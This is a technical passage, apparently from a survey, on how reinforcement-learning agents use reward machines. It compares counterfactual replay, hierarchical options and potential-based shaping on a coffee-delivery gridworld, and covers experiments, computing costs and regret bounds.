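The simplest way out is to set a deadline. An agent told to "deliver the coffee within 100 steps" has either succeeded or failed by step 100, and for many errands such a goal is closer to what people want. Yang and colleagues also list weaker options. One is to accept whatever precision the algorithm reaches in the time available, which may be none. Another is to assume that the designer knows something about the environment, such as its smallest transition probability. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) continues the work on special classes of environment.

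### Expressing history without showing the machine

These results about what a reward machine can express hold whether or not the agent can see the machine, because combining the environment state with the machine state is enough to make the reward Markovian.

Donnelly and colleagues isolated the effect of seeing the current state by comparing their method with RMLGym, an earlier system that computes rewards with the same kind of monitor but doesn't pass the monitor's state to the agent. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes to visit A, B, C and D in order. The agent that could see the monitor state learned to succeed every time, even without intermediate rewards for progress. It used plain Q-learning and couldn't see the specification itself. The RMLGym agent never became reliable, for the same reason that a learner that sees only cells fails at the coffee errand.

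The pushdown agent that saw only the top of the stack learned more than the one that saw the whole stack. Adding more of the machine's memory to the agent's state gives the agent a bigger table to fill, and it helps only if the extra detail changes what the agent should do.

In the number-reading task, Donnelly and colleagues trained two agents on the same counting automaton, with the same states and rewards. One used ordinary Q-learning. The other also used the machine's structure to generate counterfactual experiences, as CRM does, and it learned faster on the numbers that both agents could handle.

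## How does a learning agent use the structure it is shown?

The faster of Donnelly and colleagues' two agents was faster because of its learning rule. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe a baseline rule that uses only the current machine state, and three methods that use more of the machine. One replays every step in all the machine states, one splits the task into subtasks, and one adds intermediate rewards. The coffee errand is small enough to work through each of them by hand. As before, the machine is in $u_0$ until the agent has coffee and in $u_1$ afterwards, the only reward is 1 for the delivery, and $\gamma = 0.9$.

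### The baseline: Q-learning on product states

The baseline stores one estimate $\tilde q(s,u,a)$ for each combination of environment state, machine state and action. When the agent takes action $a$ in $\langle s,u \rangle$, receives $r$ and arrives in $\langle s',u' \rangle$, the update is ordinary Q-learning with one more index:

$$\tilde q(s,u,a) \xleftarrow{\alpha} r + \gamma \max_{a'} \tilde q(s',u',a')$$

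The arrow means the estimate on the left moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to the target on the right. If the step ends the episode, the target is just $r$.

Suppose all estimates start at 0 and $\alpha = 0.5$. The agent wanders into the office without coffee. The target is 0, so nothing changes. Later it picks up its first coffee, and the target is 0 again because every estimate for $u_1$ is still 0. No estimate rises until the agent happens to carry a coffee into the office. After that, the nonzero estimates spread back by about one move per trip, first along the route between coffee and office in $u_1$, and then across the pick-up into $u_0$.

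The baseline keeps Q-learning's guarantee of eventually finding an optimal policy, but the guarantee doesn't limit how long learning takes. The reward an agent loses while learning, compared with acting optimally from the start, is called regret. According to *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024), standard algorithms with regret guarantees keep them when run on product states, but may explore inefficiently because they don't use the problem's special structure. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines* (2024) shows that with $Q$ machine states, $O$ environment states, $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps and $T$ steps in total, a standard algorithm's regret grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{QOAHT}$. Quadrupling the number of machine states therefore doubles this lower bound. The paper also shows that an algorithm designed for reward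 machines can have regret that depends on the number of environment states but not on the number of machine states.

Walking from the corridor into the office works the same way with and without coffee, but the baseline has to learn about it twice, which is wasteful.

### Replaying each step in every machine state

Counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM) removes this duplication. After each real step from $s$ to $s'$, the program passes the learner one experience for every machine state $\bar u$:

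$$\big(\langle s, \bar u \rangle,\; a,\; \bar r,\; \langle s', \bar u' \rangle\big)$$

where $\bar r$ and $\bar u'$ are the reward and the next machine state that the step would have produced if the machine had been in $\bar u$. The learner then applies the baseline's update to each experience. In the tabular version this takes two additional lines of code. Here is the agent's first visit to the office, without coffee and with all estimates at 0:

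| Machine state | Reward | Next machine state | Target | New estimate for this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ (real) | 0 | $u_0$ | 0 | 0 |
| $u_1$ (replayed) | 1 | end | 1 | 0.5 |

The agent has earned nothing, but its estimate for entering the office with coffee has already risen to 0.5. If it keeps wandering, it can learn the way to the office from every cell before it ever picks up coffee. Suppose it has done so, and the coffee cell is eight steps from the office. The best estimate for that cell in $u_1$ is then about $0.9^7$, or 0.48. When the agent picks up its first coffee, the target for that step is $0.9 \times 0.48 = 0.43$, where the baseline's target was 0. Through the same replay, an agent that crosses a coffee cell while already carrying coffee learns something about fetching it.

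CRM needs an off-policy learner because the agent uses the replayed steps to learn how to behave in $u_1$ while it acts on its estimates for $u_0$.

Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that CRM with tabular Q-learning converges to an optimal policy in the limit, under the usual condition that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof for Q-learning requires the next state in each experience to occur with its true probability. In the product process, that probability is $p(s'|s,a)$ whatever the machine state, because the reward and next machine state follow from $s'$ by fixed rules. A replayed experience uses an $s'$ that the environment produced, so it is as good a sample as one the agent would have had in that machine state.

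All this assumes that the machine state doesn't affect how the environment behaves. Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, study a case where it does. In one of their simulations, a patient's symptoms tend to worsen until the agent has visited certain gene sites in the right order, and tend to improve from then on. An automaton tracks the visits. A step from before the change is poor evidence of what the same action does afterwards, so replaying it in every automaton state would mix two different sets of dynamics. Corazza and colleagues replay a step only in automaton states with the same dynamics as the one where it occurred, and show that Q-learning still converges to the optimum if the automaton is correct. The number of extra updates depends on the task. In their traffic-light simulation, six automaton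 states share the dynamics that apply before congestion sets in, so each step in that period produces six updates. In the patient simulation, each step produces only one update once the patient has started to recover.

A milder version of the problem can arise in the office. Suppose the environment state includes a flag for "carrying coffee". The agent enters the office with the flag off, and CRM replays the step in $u_1$. The replay is valid, but the machine is never actually in $u_1$, the state after coffee is collected, while the flag is off. The table entry the agent needs, for $u_1$ with the flag on, stays at 0. The replay is therefore useless to a tabular agent, though a neural network might generalize some of it to states with the flag on. So a designer who adds information to the environment state to make the reward Markovian may also remove most of what CRM could gain.

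Replay also adds little when the agent can't reach a later stage's goal by chance during an earlier stage. Toro Icarte and colleagues built such a task for their simulated running robot, which has to pass points B, C, D and E and receives a large reward only at F. The machine is a chain of six states. Replaying a step near B as if the machine were in its last state earns no reward, because the robot still isn't at F. In the office task, an agent without coffee can walk into the office at any time, and replaying that step as if it had coffee earns the reward.

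#### The earlier version, QRM

CRM is a reformulation of Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), the algorithm in the 2018 paper. QRM keeps a separate function $\tilde q_u$ for each machine state, and uses every step to update all of them:

$$\tilde q_u(s,a) \xleftarrow{\alpha} r_u + \gamma \max_{a'} \tilde q_{u'}(s',a')$$

where $r_u$ is the reward that the step earns in machine state $u$, and $u'$ is the machine state that follows. With tables, the two algorithms are identical, since cutting one table into slices by machine state changes no entry in it. With neural networks they differ. QRM trains one network per machine state, while CRM trains a single network that receives the machine state as an input. CRM is much simpler to build, because the program only has to add the replayed experiences to the store of past steps from which the network learns. Neither version keeps the convergence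 guarantee, which deep Q-networks lack to begin with.

Toro Icarte and colleagues designed QRM to learn several tasks at once. Their example has three machines with 13 states in total: one for coffee, one for a patrol, and one for coffee with mail. An agent that enters the office while on patrol updates all 13 functions, so it also gets better at deliveries it isn't making. QRM converges to an optimal policy for every task. The researchers suggest updating a random subset of the functions if there are too many to update at each step.

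*Do It for HER* (2026) combines this idea with hindsight experience replay, which lets an agent learn from failed attempts by treating what it did achieve as if that had been the goal. The combined method copies a whole trajectory once per automaton state, then applies hindsight to each copy, giving two artificial trajectories per state.

### One subpolicy for each transition

Hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM) uses the machine's graph to divide the task. For every pair of machine states $\langle u, u_t \rangle$ with a transition from $u$ to $u_t$, the agent learns an option, which is a subpolicy with rules for when it may start and when it stops. The option for $\langle u, u_t \rangle$ may start whenever the machine is in $u$, and it stops as soon as the machine leaves $u$ or the episode ends. A higher-level policy selects which option to run next.

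For the coffee task, the useful options are "get coffee" ($u_0$ to $u_1$) and "go to the office" ($u_1$ to the end), so the chooser has little to decide. The coffee and mail task has nine options, five for moving between machine states and four for staying in the same state. Here the chooser can learn to fetch the closer item first. Toro Icarte and colleagues left out the options for staying in the same state and those for breaking decorations in their experiments.

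Each option trains on its own reward, which is the machine's reward plus a bonus $r^+$ if the machine moves to the option's target and a penalty $r^-$ if it moves to some other state. They set $r^+ = 1$ and $r^- = 0$. All options learn from every step, by the same kind of replay as in CRM. The chooser trains on the machine's real rewards, without the bonus. If an option takes $k$ steps and collects a discounted reward of $R$ on the way, the chooser's update is

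$$\tilde q(s,u,u_t) \xleftarrow{\alpha} R + \gamma^{k} \max_{u'_t} \tilde q(s',u',u'_t)$$

where $\langle s',u' \rangle$ is the product state in which the option stopped.

The bonus gives the agent something to learn from early on. The first time the agent reaches a coffee cell, the "get coffee" option receives a reward of 1, even if the agent has never been near the office. This is why HRM does well on the running robot's task of reaching F, where CRM does poorly.

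But the same bonus can make the agent settle on a worse policy. Suppose the building has two coffee stations, and the nearer one is in the wrong direction.

| | Nearer station | Farther station |
|---|---|---|
| Steps from the start to the coffee | 3 | 5 |
| Steps from the coffee to the office | 12 | 4 |
| Bonus for "get coffee", discounted | $0.9^2 = 0.81$ | $0.9^4 = 0.66$ |
| Return for the whole errand | $0.9^{14} = 0.23$ | $0.9^8 = 0.43$ |

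The "get coffee" option goes to the nearer station, which makes the whole route longer. Its training ends with the coffee, so the twelve steps that follow don't affect what it learns. The chooser learns from the return for the whole errand, but it can't correct the mistake because it has only one option for getting coffee. With more training, the agent follows the longer route more reliably.

CRM and QRM avoid this because their values carry over from one automaton state to the next, as *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains. When the agent picks up coffee in $u_0$, the target includes the highest value estimated for that cell in $u_1$, which is $0.9^{11} = 0.31$ at the nearer station and $0.9^3 = 0.73$ at the farther one. The difference spreads back to the start and outweighs the two extra steps.

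The weakness predates reward machines. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, distinguishes two kinds of optimality for a policy with subtasks. A policy is hierarchically optimal if no other policy that fits the hierarchy earns more reward. It is recursively optimal if the policy for each subtask is optimal for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) illustrates the difference with a two-exit room, where a recursively optimal policy leaves by the nearer exit regardless of where the agent has to go next. Recursively optimal policies are still useful because a subtask that ignores its context is easy to reuse in another task.

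One way around the problem is to let the chooser also pick single actions, treated as very short options. Dietterich reports a result by Sutton, Precup and Singh that the chooser then finds the optimal policy. In the office, however, this gives the chooser the full problem of navigating cell by cell, which the options were meant to handle. Alternatively, the designer could give each coffee station its own event and its own machine state. The chooser could then compare two options for getting coffee, but the machine would be larger, and the designer would have to foresee where the shortcut matters.

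### Extra rewards from the machine alone

CRM makes better use of the steps an agent has taken, but it doesn't help an agent that has not yet encountered any event that matters. Reward shaping tries to help by adding intermediate rewards, but adding them carelessly is risky. If a robot receives a bonus whenever it moves closer to the office and no penalty for moving away, it can collect the bonus indefinitely by stepping back and forth. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, reports that early users of shaping had this problem.

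Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of shaping that is safe. The designer assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and every step from $s$ to $s'$ earns an extra

$$F(s,s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

An agent that walks in a circle gains nothing from the added reward $F$, because it loses as the potential $\Phi$ falls what it gained as $\Phi$ rose. Adding $F$ therefore leaves the optimal policies unchanged for any choice of $\Phi$. Any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive constant, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment.

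The remaining question is where the potentials come from. Camacho and colleagues compute them from the reward machine, before the agent has taken a step. They treat the machine as a small decision process of its own, in which the "actions" are sets of events and the agent can make any of them happen at will. Value iteration, a standard algorithm for decision processes with known dynamics, then repeats one update for each machine state until nothing changes:

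$$v(u) \leftarrow \max_{\sigma} \left[ \delta_r(u,\sigma) + \gamma\, v(\delta_u(u,\sigma)) \right]$$

All values start at 0. On the first pass, $v(u_1)$ becomes 1, since "office" earns 1 and ends the task, while $v(u_0)$ stays at 0. On the second pass, $v(u_0)$ becomes $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. The third pass changes nothing. The values are optimistic because they are calculated as if coffee were one step away and the office one step further. The method works only for simple reward machines, because a more general reward can depend on environment states and actions, which this calculation doesn't include.

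#### The numbers

Camacho and colleagues set the potential to the negative of the value, so $\Phi(u_0) = -0.9$, $\Phi(u_1) = -1$, and $\Phi = 0$ at the end. This gives the following extra rewards:

| Step | Machine's reward | Extra reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting before coffee ($u_0 \to u_0$) | 0 | $0.9(-0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09$ | 0.09 |
| picking up coffee ($u_0 \to u_1$) | 0 | $0.9(-1) + 0.9 = 0$ | 0 |
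| waiting after coffee ($u_1 \to u_1$) | 0 | $0.9(-1) + 1 = 0.1$ | 0.1 |
| breaking a decoration before coffee | 0 | $0 + 0.9 = 0.9$ | 0.9 |
| breaking a decoration after coffee | 0 | $0 + 1 = 1$ | 1 |
| delivering the coffee | 1 | $0 + 1 = 1$ | 2 |

"Waiting" here covers any step that leaves the machine in the same state, including useful walking. The table looks perverse because the agent earns nothing for picking up coffee but 0.9 or 1 for smashing a vase.

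The totals over a whole episode are another matter. Grześ adds up the extra rewards for an episode of $N$ steps. Almost all the potentials cancel, because each one enters once with a plus sign and once, a step later, with a minus sign. What remains is

$$\text{shaped return} = \text{original return} + \gamma^N \Phi(\text{end}) - \Phi(\text{start})$$

With $\Phi(\text{end}) = 0$ and $\Phi(\text{start}) = -0.9$, every policy's return from the start rises by exactly 0.9.

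| Behaviour | Original return | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|
| breaks a decoration on the first step | 0 | 0.9 |
| wanders for ever without coffee | 0 | $0.09 / (1 - 0.9) = 0.9$ |
| gets coffee on step 5, breaks a decoration on step 6 | 0 | $0.31 + 0 + 0.59 = 0.9$ |
| gets coffee on step 5, delivers on step 13 | 0.28 | $0.31 + 0 + 0.31 + 0.56 = 1.18$ |

The agent gets 0.9 at once for breaking a decoration, the same total it would have collected in small rewards over time by not breaking any. It gains nothing by taking the 0.9 early, and it gives up the chance of a delivery. From any product state with the machine in $u_1$, the shift is 1 instead of 0.9, but it is the same for every action, so the best action doesn't change.

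#### Which sign?

The negative sign is still odd. With $\Phi = +v$, the extra rewards would all change sign, so the agent would receive $-0.09$ or $-0.1$ for waiting and $-0.9$ or $-1$ for breaking a decoration, and the ranking of policies would again stay the same. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* follows that convention, with higher potentials for machine states closer to success. When its agent is unsure of the machine state, it uses the average potential over the states it considers possible. Toro Icarte and colleagues justify the negative sign by saying that waiting earns more after coffee than before it, which encourages the agent to fetch some. That incentive is weak, since the step that fetches the coffee earns nothing and the total extra reward is the same whether or not the agent fetches it.

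*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) gives a better way to compare the two signs. It compares a Q-learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to all its estimates for state $s$. Given the same experiences, the two always make identical updates, because the term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ enters the first learner's updates through the reward and the second's through its starting estimates for $s'$ and $s$. With the usual rules for choosing actions, they also behave identically. So shaping can only change a tabular Q-learner's starting point.

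In the gridworld experiments by Toro Icarte and colleagues, all estimates started at 2, well above any return the coffee task can give. Shaping with the negative potentials is equivalent to starting at 1.1 in $u_0$ and 1 in $u_1$. The highest possible values in those states are 0.9 and 1, so shaping removed most of the excess, which may be why it helped in those experiments. Positive potentials would have raised the starting estimates to 2.9 and 3.

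If the estimates start at 0, the negative sign does harm. The first harmless move the agent tries earns 0.09, which raises its estimate above those of all the untried moves, so the agent keeps repeating it unless its exploration rule makes it try another. Wiewiora warns that an agent whose estimates start below the true values may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to first reach a goal. If the estimates start above the true values and the environment has no randomness, the time is only polynomial. A designer who uses this kind of shaping should therefore consider the sign and the starting estimates together.

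With either sign, shaping doesn't show the agent where the coffee is. The potentials depend only on the machine state, so all harmless moves before coffee earn the same 0.09, whether towards the coffee or away from it. *Disentangled Planning and Control in Vision Based Robotics via Reward Machines* (2020) describes the ideal case, with potentials that depend on a machine state's distance from the goal. If the agent can bring about every transition of the machine with a single reliable action, shaping reduces all optimal values to zero, and the agent only has to compare immediate rewards. The office is far from that ideal because fetching coffee takes many moves.

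#### Endings

The argument that totals shift by a constant holds only if the potential is zero wherever an episode ends. Giving "delivered" a higher potential than "broke a decoration" can therefore change which policy is optimal. Grześ gives an example with two endings, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the ending with no reward becomes the optimal choice for any discount factor above 10/99. A nonzero potential shared by all endings can also change the optimal policy, because the term $\gamma^N \Phi(\text{end})$ depends on how long the episode lasts.

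Time limits make it easy to break the rule by accident. Suppose the simulator stops each episode after 10 steps, the learner treats this as a true ending, and the potential isn't reset to zero. An agent that is still looking for coffee at that point ends with a shaped return of $0.9 - 0.9 \times 0.9^{10} = 0.59$. One that is on its way with coffee ends with $0.9 - 0.9^{10} = 0.55$. One that broke a decoration ends with the full 0.9. If the agent can't finish the errand in 10 steps, the optimal policy is now to break a decoration. Grześ's remedy is to count the potential as zero in the state where an episode stops, but to use the normal value when the agent passes through that state in other episodes.

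Toro Icarte and colleagues found that shaping slowed HRM down and weren't certain why. The same rule may explain it. The "get coffee" option ends when the machine enters $u_1$, where the potential is $-1$. If the option trains on shaped rewards, reaching the coffee on step $N$ is worth $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.9^{N-1}$, while wandering forever or breaking a decoration is worth 0.9. For coffee three steps away, shaping reduces the advantage of fetching it from 0.81 to 0.08. Fetching the coffee is still the best choice, but the learner needs much more accurate estimates to detect such a small difference.

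### What each method needs

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a reward machine is a way to represent a reward, and that shaping is only one of its uses. The methods also differ in how much of the machine they show the learner. With shaping, a designer can compute the potentials in advance and give the learner only the current machine state and the adjusted rewards. CRM and HRM have to evaluate the machine at every step. A designer can also combine shaping with CRM if each replayed experience gets the extra reward for its own machine state.

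| Method | What it needs to see | Does it preserve the optimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | the current machine state and the reward | yes, with tables |
| CRM and QRM | the events after each step, and the machine's transitions and rewards in every state | yes, with tables, if the machine state doesn't affect the environment |
| HRM | the same as CRM, and which machine states have a transition between them | no: each option ignores what comes after it |
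| Shaping by value iteration | the whole machine before training, which must be a simple one; then the current machine state | yes, if the potential is zero wherever an episode ends |

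## How much faster do agents learn, and at what price?

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested CRM, HRM and shaping in four simulated environments. The baseline agent was given the reward machine's current state but did not use the rest of the machine. CRM and HRM beat it in every experiment, though the margins varied widely.

### Two gridworlds

In the office, the agent had four tasks: deliver coffee, deliver mail, deliver both, and patrol A to D, always without breaking a decoration. It switched to the next task after every episode. Over 60 runs, CRM quickly learned to do all four tasks optimally and far outperformed the baseline. HRM improved faster than CRM at first but ended with worse policies, because each subpolicy is trained without regard to what comes next. In another 60 runs, the agent had only one task, delivering both coffee and mail. CRM still beat the baseline, but by less, because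 a single task has fewer machine states in which to replay each step.

The second grid resembles the game Minecraft. The agent collects raw materials and makes things from them, and the longest of its ten tasks has five stages: get wood, use the workbench, get iron, use the toolshed, use the axe. Toro Icarte and colleagues ran each method six times on each of ten random maps. The methods ranked the same as in the office, but the gap was much larger, and they call plain Q-learning "hopeless" here. An agent that explores at random seldom completes all five stages, and until it does, plain Q-learning has no reward to learn from.

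These experiments also corrected two weaknesses of the 2018 paper. The earlier tests always had several tasks, which gave some readers the impression that the method needed them. The earlier tests also scored agents by discounted return, which exaggerates small differences. Suppose the best policy finishes in 100 steps and another takes 104. The slower policy gets 0.66 of the best policy's score with $\gamma = 0.9$, and 0.41 with $\gamma = 0.8$. The newer experiments use the average reward per step, so the slower policy gets 0.96 of the best score whatever the discount factor.

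### Moving balls and a running robot

In the water world, the agent is a ball that moves among coloured balls bouncing around a box. A typical task is to touch red, then green, then blue, and no other colour in between. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so the agents used neural networks instead of tables. The experiment used ten tasks and ten random maps, with two runs per map. CRM reached the best policies both with all ten tasks and with a single task.

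Shaping helped the baseline and CRM in the grids, but it made every method worse when the agent learned all ten water-world tasks, and it brought no benefit with the running robot. The starting estimates may be part of the reason. In the grids they were far too high, and shaping corrected them. A new neural network usually outputs values near 0, so the same shaping would effectively make the starting estimates too low. This is only a guess, since shaping is exactly equivalent to changing the starting estimates only when they are stored in a table.

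The running robot has six joints, and at every step the agent chooses how much force to apply to each. In one task, the robot had to run back and forth between points A and B as often as possible in 1,000 steps. By the end of training, it completed about 9 laps with CRM and about 6 with HRM, averaged over 20 runs. The robot trained with CRM learned to brake before each turning point, while the one trained with HRM ran at full speed until it reached the point and then needed several more steps to stop and turn around.

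Toro Icarte and colleagues trained the baseline for 30 million steps, over three days of computing, and it still did no better than random. This is stronger evidence than a faster learning curve would be, because more training would probably not have closed the gap. Unlike the baseline, CRM can learn from reaching A even when the machine is waiting for B.

The other robot task, the race past B, C, D and E to F, was designed to suit HRM, which reached F in under 90 steps. CRM took about 120 steps in some runs and was unreliable overall. HRM could learn from its bonuses along the way, and its shortsightedness did it little harm because running as fast as possible to the next point is close to the best way of reaching F.

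### The price in computing time

CRM and HRM need fewer steps but do more work per step, because they make many updates where the baseline makes one. These are the average running times:

| Experiment | Baseline | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, one task | 2.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 16.1 seconds |
| Office, four tasks | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
| Minecraft-like grid, one task | 0.9 minutes | 6.3 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
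| Minecraft-like grid, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
| Water world, one task | 3.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.8 hours |
| Water world, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |
| Running robot, back and forth | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Running robot, race to F | 7.1 hours | 7.4 hours | 5.7 hours |

The extra running time is small for a single task with neural networks, because a graphics processor handles the extra experiences in parallel. It is large when the agent learns many tasks at once, which is also when CRM gains most. With ten water-world tasks, CRM took 7.5 times as long as the baseline and HRM 12 times as long.

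Whether CRM's extra computing is worthwhile depends on where the agent learns. On a physical robot, each step takes real time and wears out the hardware, so a few more hours of computing matter little. In a fast simulator, the baseline could take several times as many steps as CRM in the same time, and about 38 times as many on the ten-task Minecraft-like grid. A designer with a fast simulator should therefore compare the methods by hours as well as by steps.

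### What the theory guarantees

Regret bounds address a question that experiments can't settle, which is whether the advantage will last as reward machines grow. These bounds are upper limits on how much reward an agent loses while it learns. In *Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2023) derived the first such bounds tailored to reward machines, for tasks that never end.

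As before, $Q$, $O$ and $A$ count the machine states, environment states and actions, $T$ is the total number of steps and $H$ the length of an episode. $D$ is the diameter of the product process: the expected number of steps between the two product states that are hardest to connect, when the agent takes the fastest route. $E$ is the largest number of event sets that matter in any one machine state. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds compare as follows:

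| Setting | Standard algorithm on product states | Algorithm that uses the structure |
|---|---|---|
| endless task, deterministic machine | $D\,QO\sqrt{AT}$ | $D\,O\sqrt{AT}$ |
| endless task, machine with unknown random transitions | $D\,QO\sqrt{AT}$ | $D\sqrt{(Q^2E + O^2A)\,T}$ |
| episodes, known machine | at least $\sqrt{HQOAT}$ | $\sqrt{HOAT}$ for large $T$ |

For a deterministic machine, the guarantee improves by a factor of $Q$ because the agent can pool its observations of the environment from all machine states. With a sharper statistical method, which also lowers the bound for the standard algorithm, the improvement is at least a factor of $\sqrt{Q}$.

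The middle row comes from the 2024 follow-up, *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, which covers machines with random transitions, such as one for a door that may need several card swipes. The agent sees the machine state but has to learn how the machine moves. The bound adds the terms for the machine and the environment instead of multiplying them. In an office with 108 cells, four actions, eight relevant events and ten machine states, the sum $Q^2E + O^2A$ is about 47,000, while the product $Q^2O^2A$ is about 4.7 million. The bounds contain the square roots of these quantities, so the guarantee improves about tenfold.

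Even where $Q$ no longer appears in the formula, it still matters, because a machine with more stages usually has a larger diameter $D$, as it takes longer to get from one end of the task to the other. The 2024 paper proves that in the worst case no algorithm can have a regret below the order of $\sqrt{D\,OAT}$, even if it knows the machine. For some machines, the structure also reduces the effect of the diameter. An example is a ring of $Q$ stages in which an event moves the machine one stage forwards or backwards. Crossing the ring takes about $Q/2$ moves, but for a deterministic machine the main term of the bound depends only on the distance between nearby stages, so it falls by another factor of about $Q$.

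The last row comes from *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, whose algorithm is given the machine in advance, including any random transitions. In this row, $Q$ appears only inside a logarithm. In the 108-cell office, with two machine states, a million steps and a 95% guarantee, doubling the number of machine states would raise the main term by less than 3%. But the main term dominates the bound's other terms only once $T$ reaches about $H^3O^3A^2$, which is 2.5 trillion steps in this office with 50-step episodes. The formula therefore describes how regret eventually grows, but does not help predict how long a real training run will take.

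The same paper also tested its algorithm on a simulated warehouse robot that had to collect an item, which was not ready 20% of the time, and deliver it to a spot that was busy 10% of the time. Each algorithm's exploration setting came from an equally large set of options. The algorithm that used the reward machine had lower regret than a standard algorithm run on product states in warehouses of 3 by 3, 4 by 4 and 5 by 5 cells, and the gap grew with warehouse size.

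### Seeing the state and having the machine

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) includes two agents that differ only in whether they have the machine. They provide the cleanest comparison for judging how much of the gain requires the whole machine and how much a better algorithm could get from the machine state alone.

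Both build on R-Max, an older algorithm that learns a model of its environment and plans with it. R-Max assumes that any action it hasn't tried often enough leads to the highest possible reward, so it seeks out whatever it doesn't know. If an action needs $m$ tries in each state, R-Max on product states needs up to $OQAm$ tries. QR-Max, the new algorithm, learns the environment and the machine separately. It needs up to $OAm$ tries for the environment, plus one observation for each pair of machine state and cell if the machine is deterministic:

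$$OQAm \quad \text{becomes} \quad OAm + OQ$$

Trapasso and colleagues used $m = 39$. In the 108-cell office with a four-state machine, the number of observations falls from 67,392 to 17,280. Each additional machine state adds 108 observations instead of 16,848.

QR-Max observes the current machine state but isn't given the machine's transitions. A second version, QR-MaxRM, is given the whole machine and replays each move in every machine state, as CRM does. The table gives the average number of steps, over ten runs, until each agent's policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best one.

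| Agent | What it has | Letter and coffee, 10 by 10 grid | Office with a penalty for touching ornaments | Maze with two coffee machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Max | machine state | 49,759 | 272,080 | 82,000 |
| QR-Max | machine state | 14,483 | 24,222 | 20,150 |
| QR-MaxRM | whole machine | 4,150 | 3,125 | 5,630 |
| QRM | whole machine | 162,040 | 225,140 | 9,910,340 |

Replacing R-Max with QR-Max, which doesn't need access to the machine's transitions, sped up learning by a factor of 3 to 11. Giving QR-Max the machine sped it up by a further factor of 3.5 to 8. So an agent that keeps the environment and the machine separate gets much of the benefit just from seeing the state.

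Showing an agent its reward can't make up for poor exploration. QRM is given the whole reward machine and R-Max is not, yet QRM was slower in two of the three tasks. In the maze, coffee from the nearer coffee machine earns 1 and coffee from the better one earns 1,000. QRM kept returning to the nearer one and needed almost ten million steps to stop. It replays its past experience but doesn't plan trips to places it hasn't been. The reward machine lists the reward of 1,000 from the start, but QRM can't use that information until it has delivered the better coffee or at least crossed the right cells.

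### What an agent learns when the machine is hidden

An agent that isn't given the machine state might still infer it from experience. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) tested this with small automata that read a sequence of symbols. At each step, the agent chooses the symbol with probability one half, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees all the symbols but never the automaton or its state. It earns a reward of 1 if the automaton finishes in an accepting state.

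One of the automata accepts a sequence if it contains an even number of 1s. An agent that tracks whether the count is odd or even can succeed 75% of the time, because half the time it controls the last symbol and can make the count even, and otherwise the outcome is a coin toss. An agent that plays at random succeeds 50% of the time, which is 0.67 of the best possible score.

Agents trained with A2C, a simple learning algorithm, scored 0.66 on this task, and five times as much training left them at 0.67. PPO, a stronger algorithm, reached about 0.8. The network was large enough for the task. When Allchin trained the same kind of network on the correct states, it learned to track them perfectly, even on sequences four times as long as those in training. The agents fell short because the final reward contains almost no information about whether an earlier choice was good, since a single random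 symbol late in the sequence makes odd and even equally likely.

Larger counters were harder for the agent, which had to make a binary number divisible by $k$. PPO's score fell from 0.94 of the best possible for $k = 3$ to 0.46 for $k = 11$. Allchin then added a training signal that required the network to predict the true state. This raised the score by only 0.03 for $k = 3$, but by 0.43 for $k = 11$. Information about the machine therefore helped much more when the agent couldn't find the state by itself.

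Allchin also found a way to predict which automata would be hard for agents. In a permutation automaton, no symbol takes two different states to the same next state, so no symbol resets the automaton and the agent has to keep a running count. Allchin trained agents on 153 new random automata and checked whether a simple classifier could read the automaton's state from the network's internal activity. The classifier failed for 86 of the 103 permutation automata and for 20 of the 50 others. Agents seldom did well without learning the state. They scored 0.85 or more in only two of those 106 failures.

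The coffee machine is not a permutation automaton, because the event "coffee" leads to $u_1$ from both $u_0$ and $u_1$. An agent can work out the state by remembering whether it has passed a coffee cell. The automata that Allchin extracted from seven real logs of processes such as loan applications and building permits were not permutation automata either, and agents learned all of them. Agents failed to learn the state of a barcode checksum, which was a permutation automaton. Hiding the machine therefore probably hurts learning less in ordinary errands than in tasks that require exact counting.

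#### A path the reward never mentions

Sometimes the reward machine doesn't contain the information the agent needs. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* includes MysteryPath, a task in which the agent must cross a grid along an invisible path. If it steps off the path, it goes back to the start, but the path stays the same, so it can succeed by remembering where it went wrong. The researchers trained five kinds of network with memory and one without, for 20 million steps each, and varied only the reward. The table gives success rates averaged over ten runs. In the last column, the agent also received a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places.

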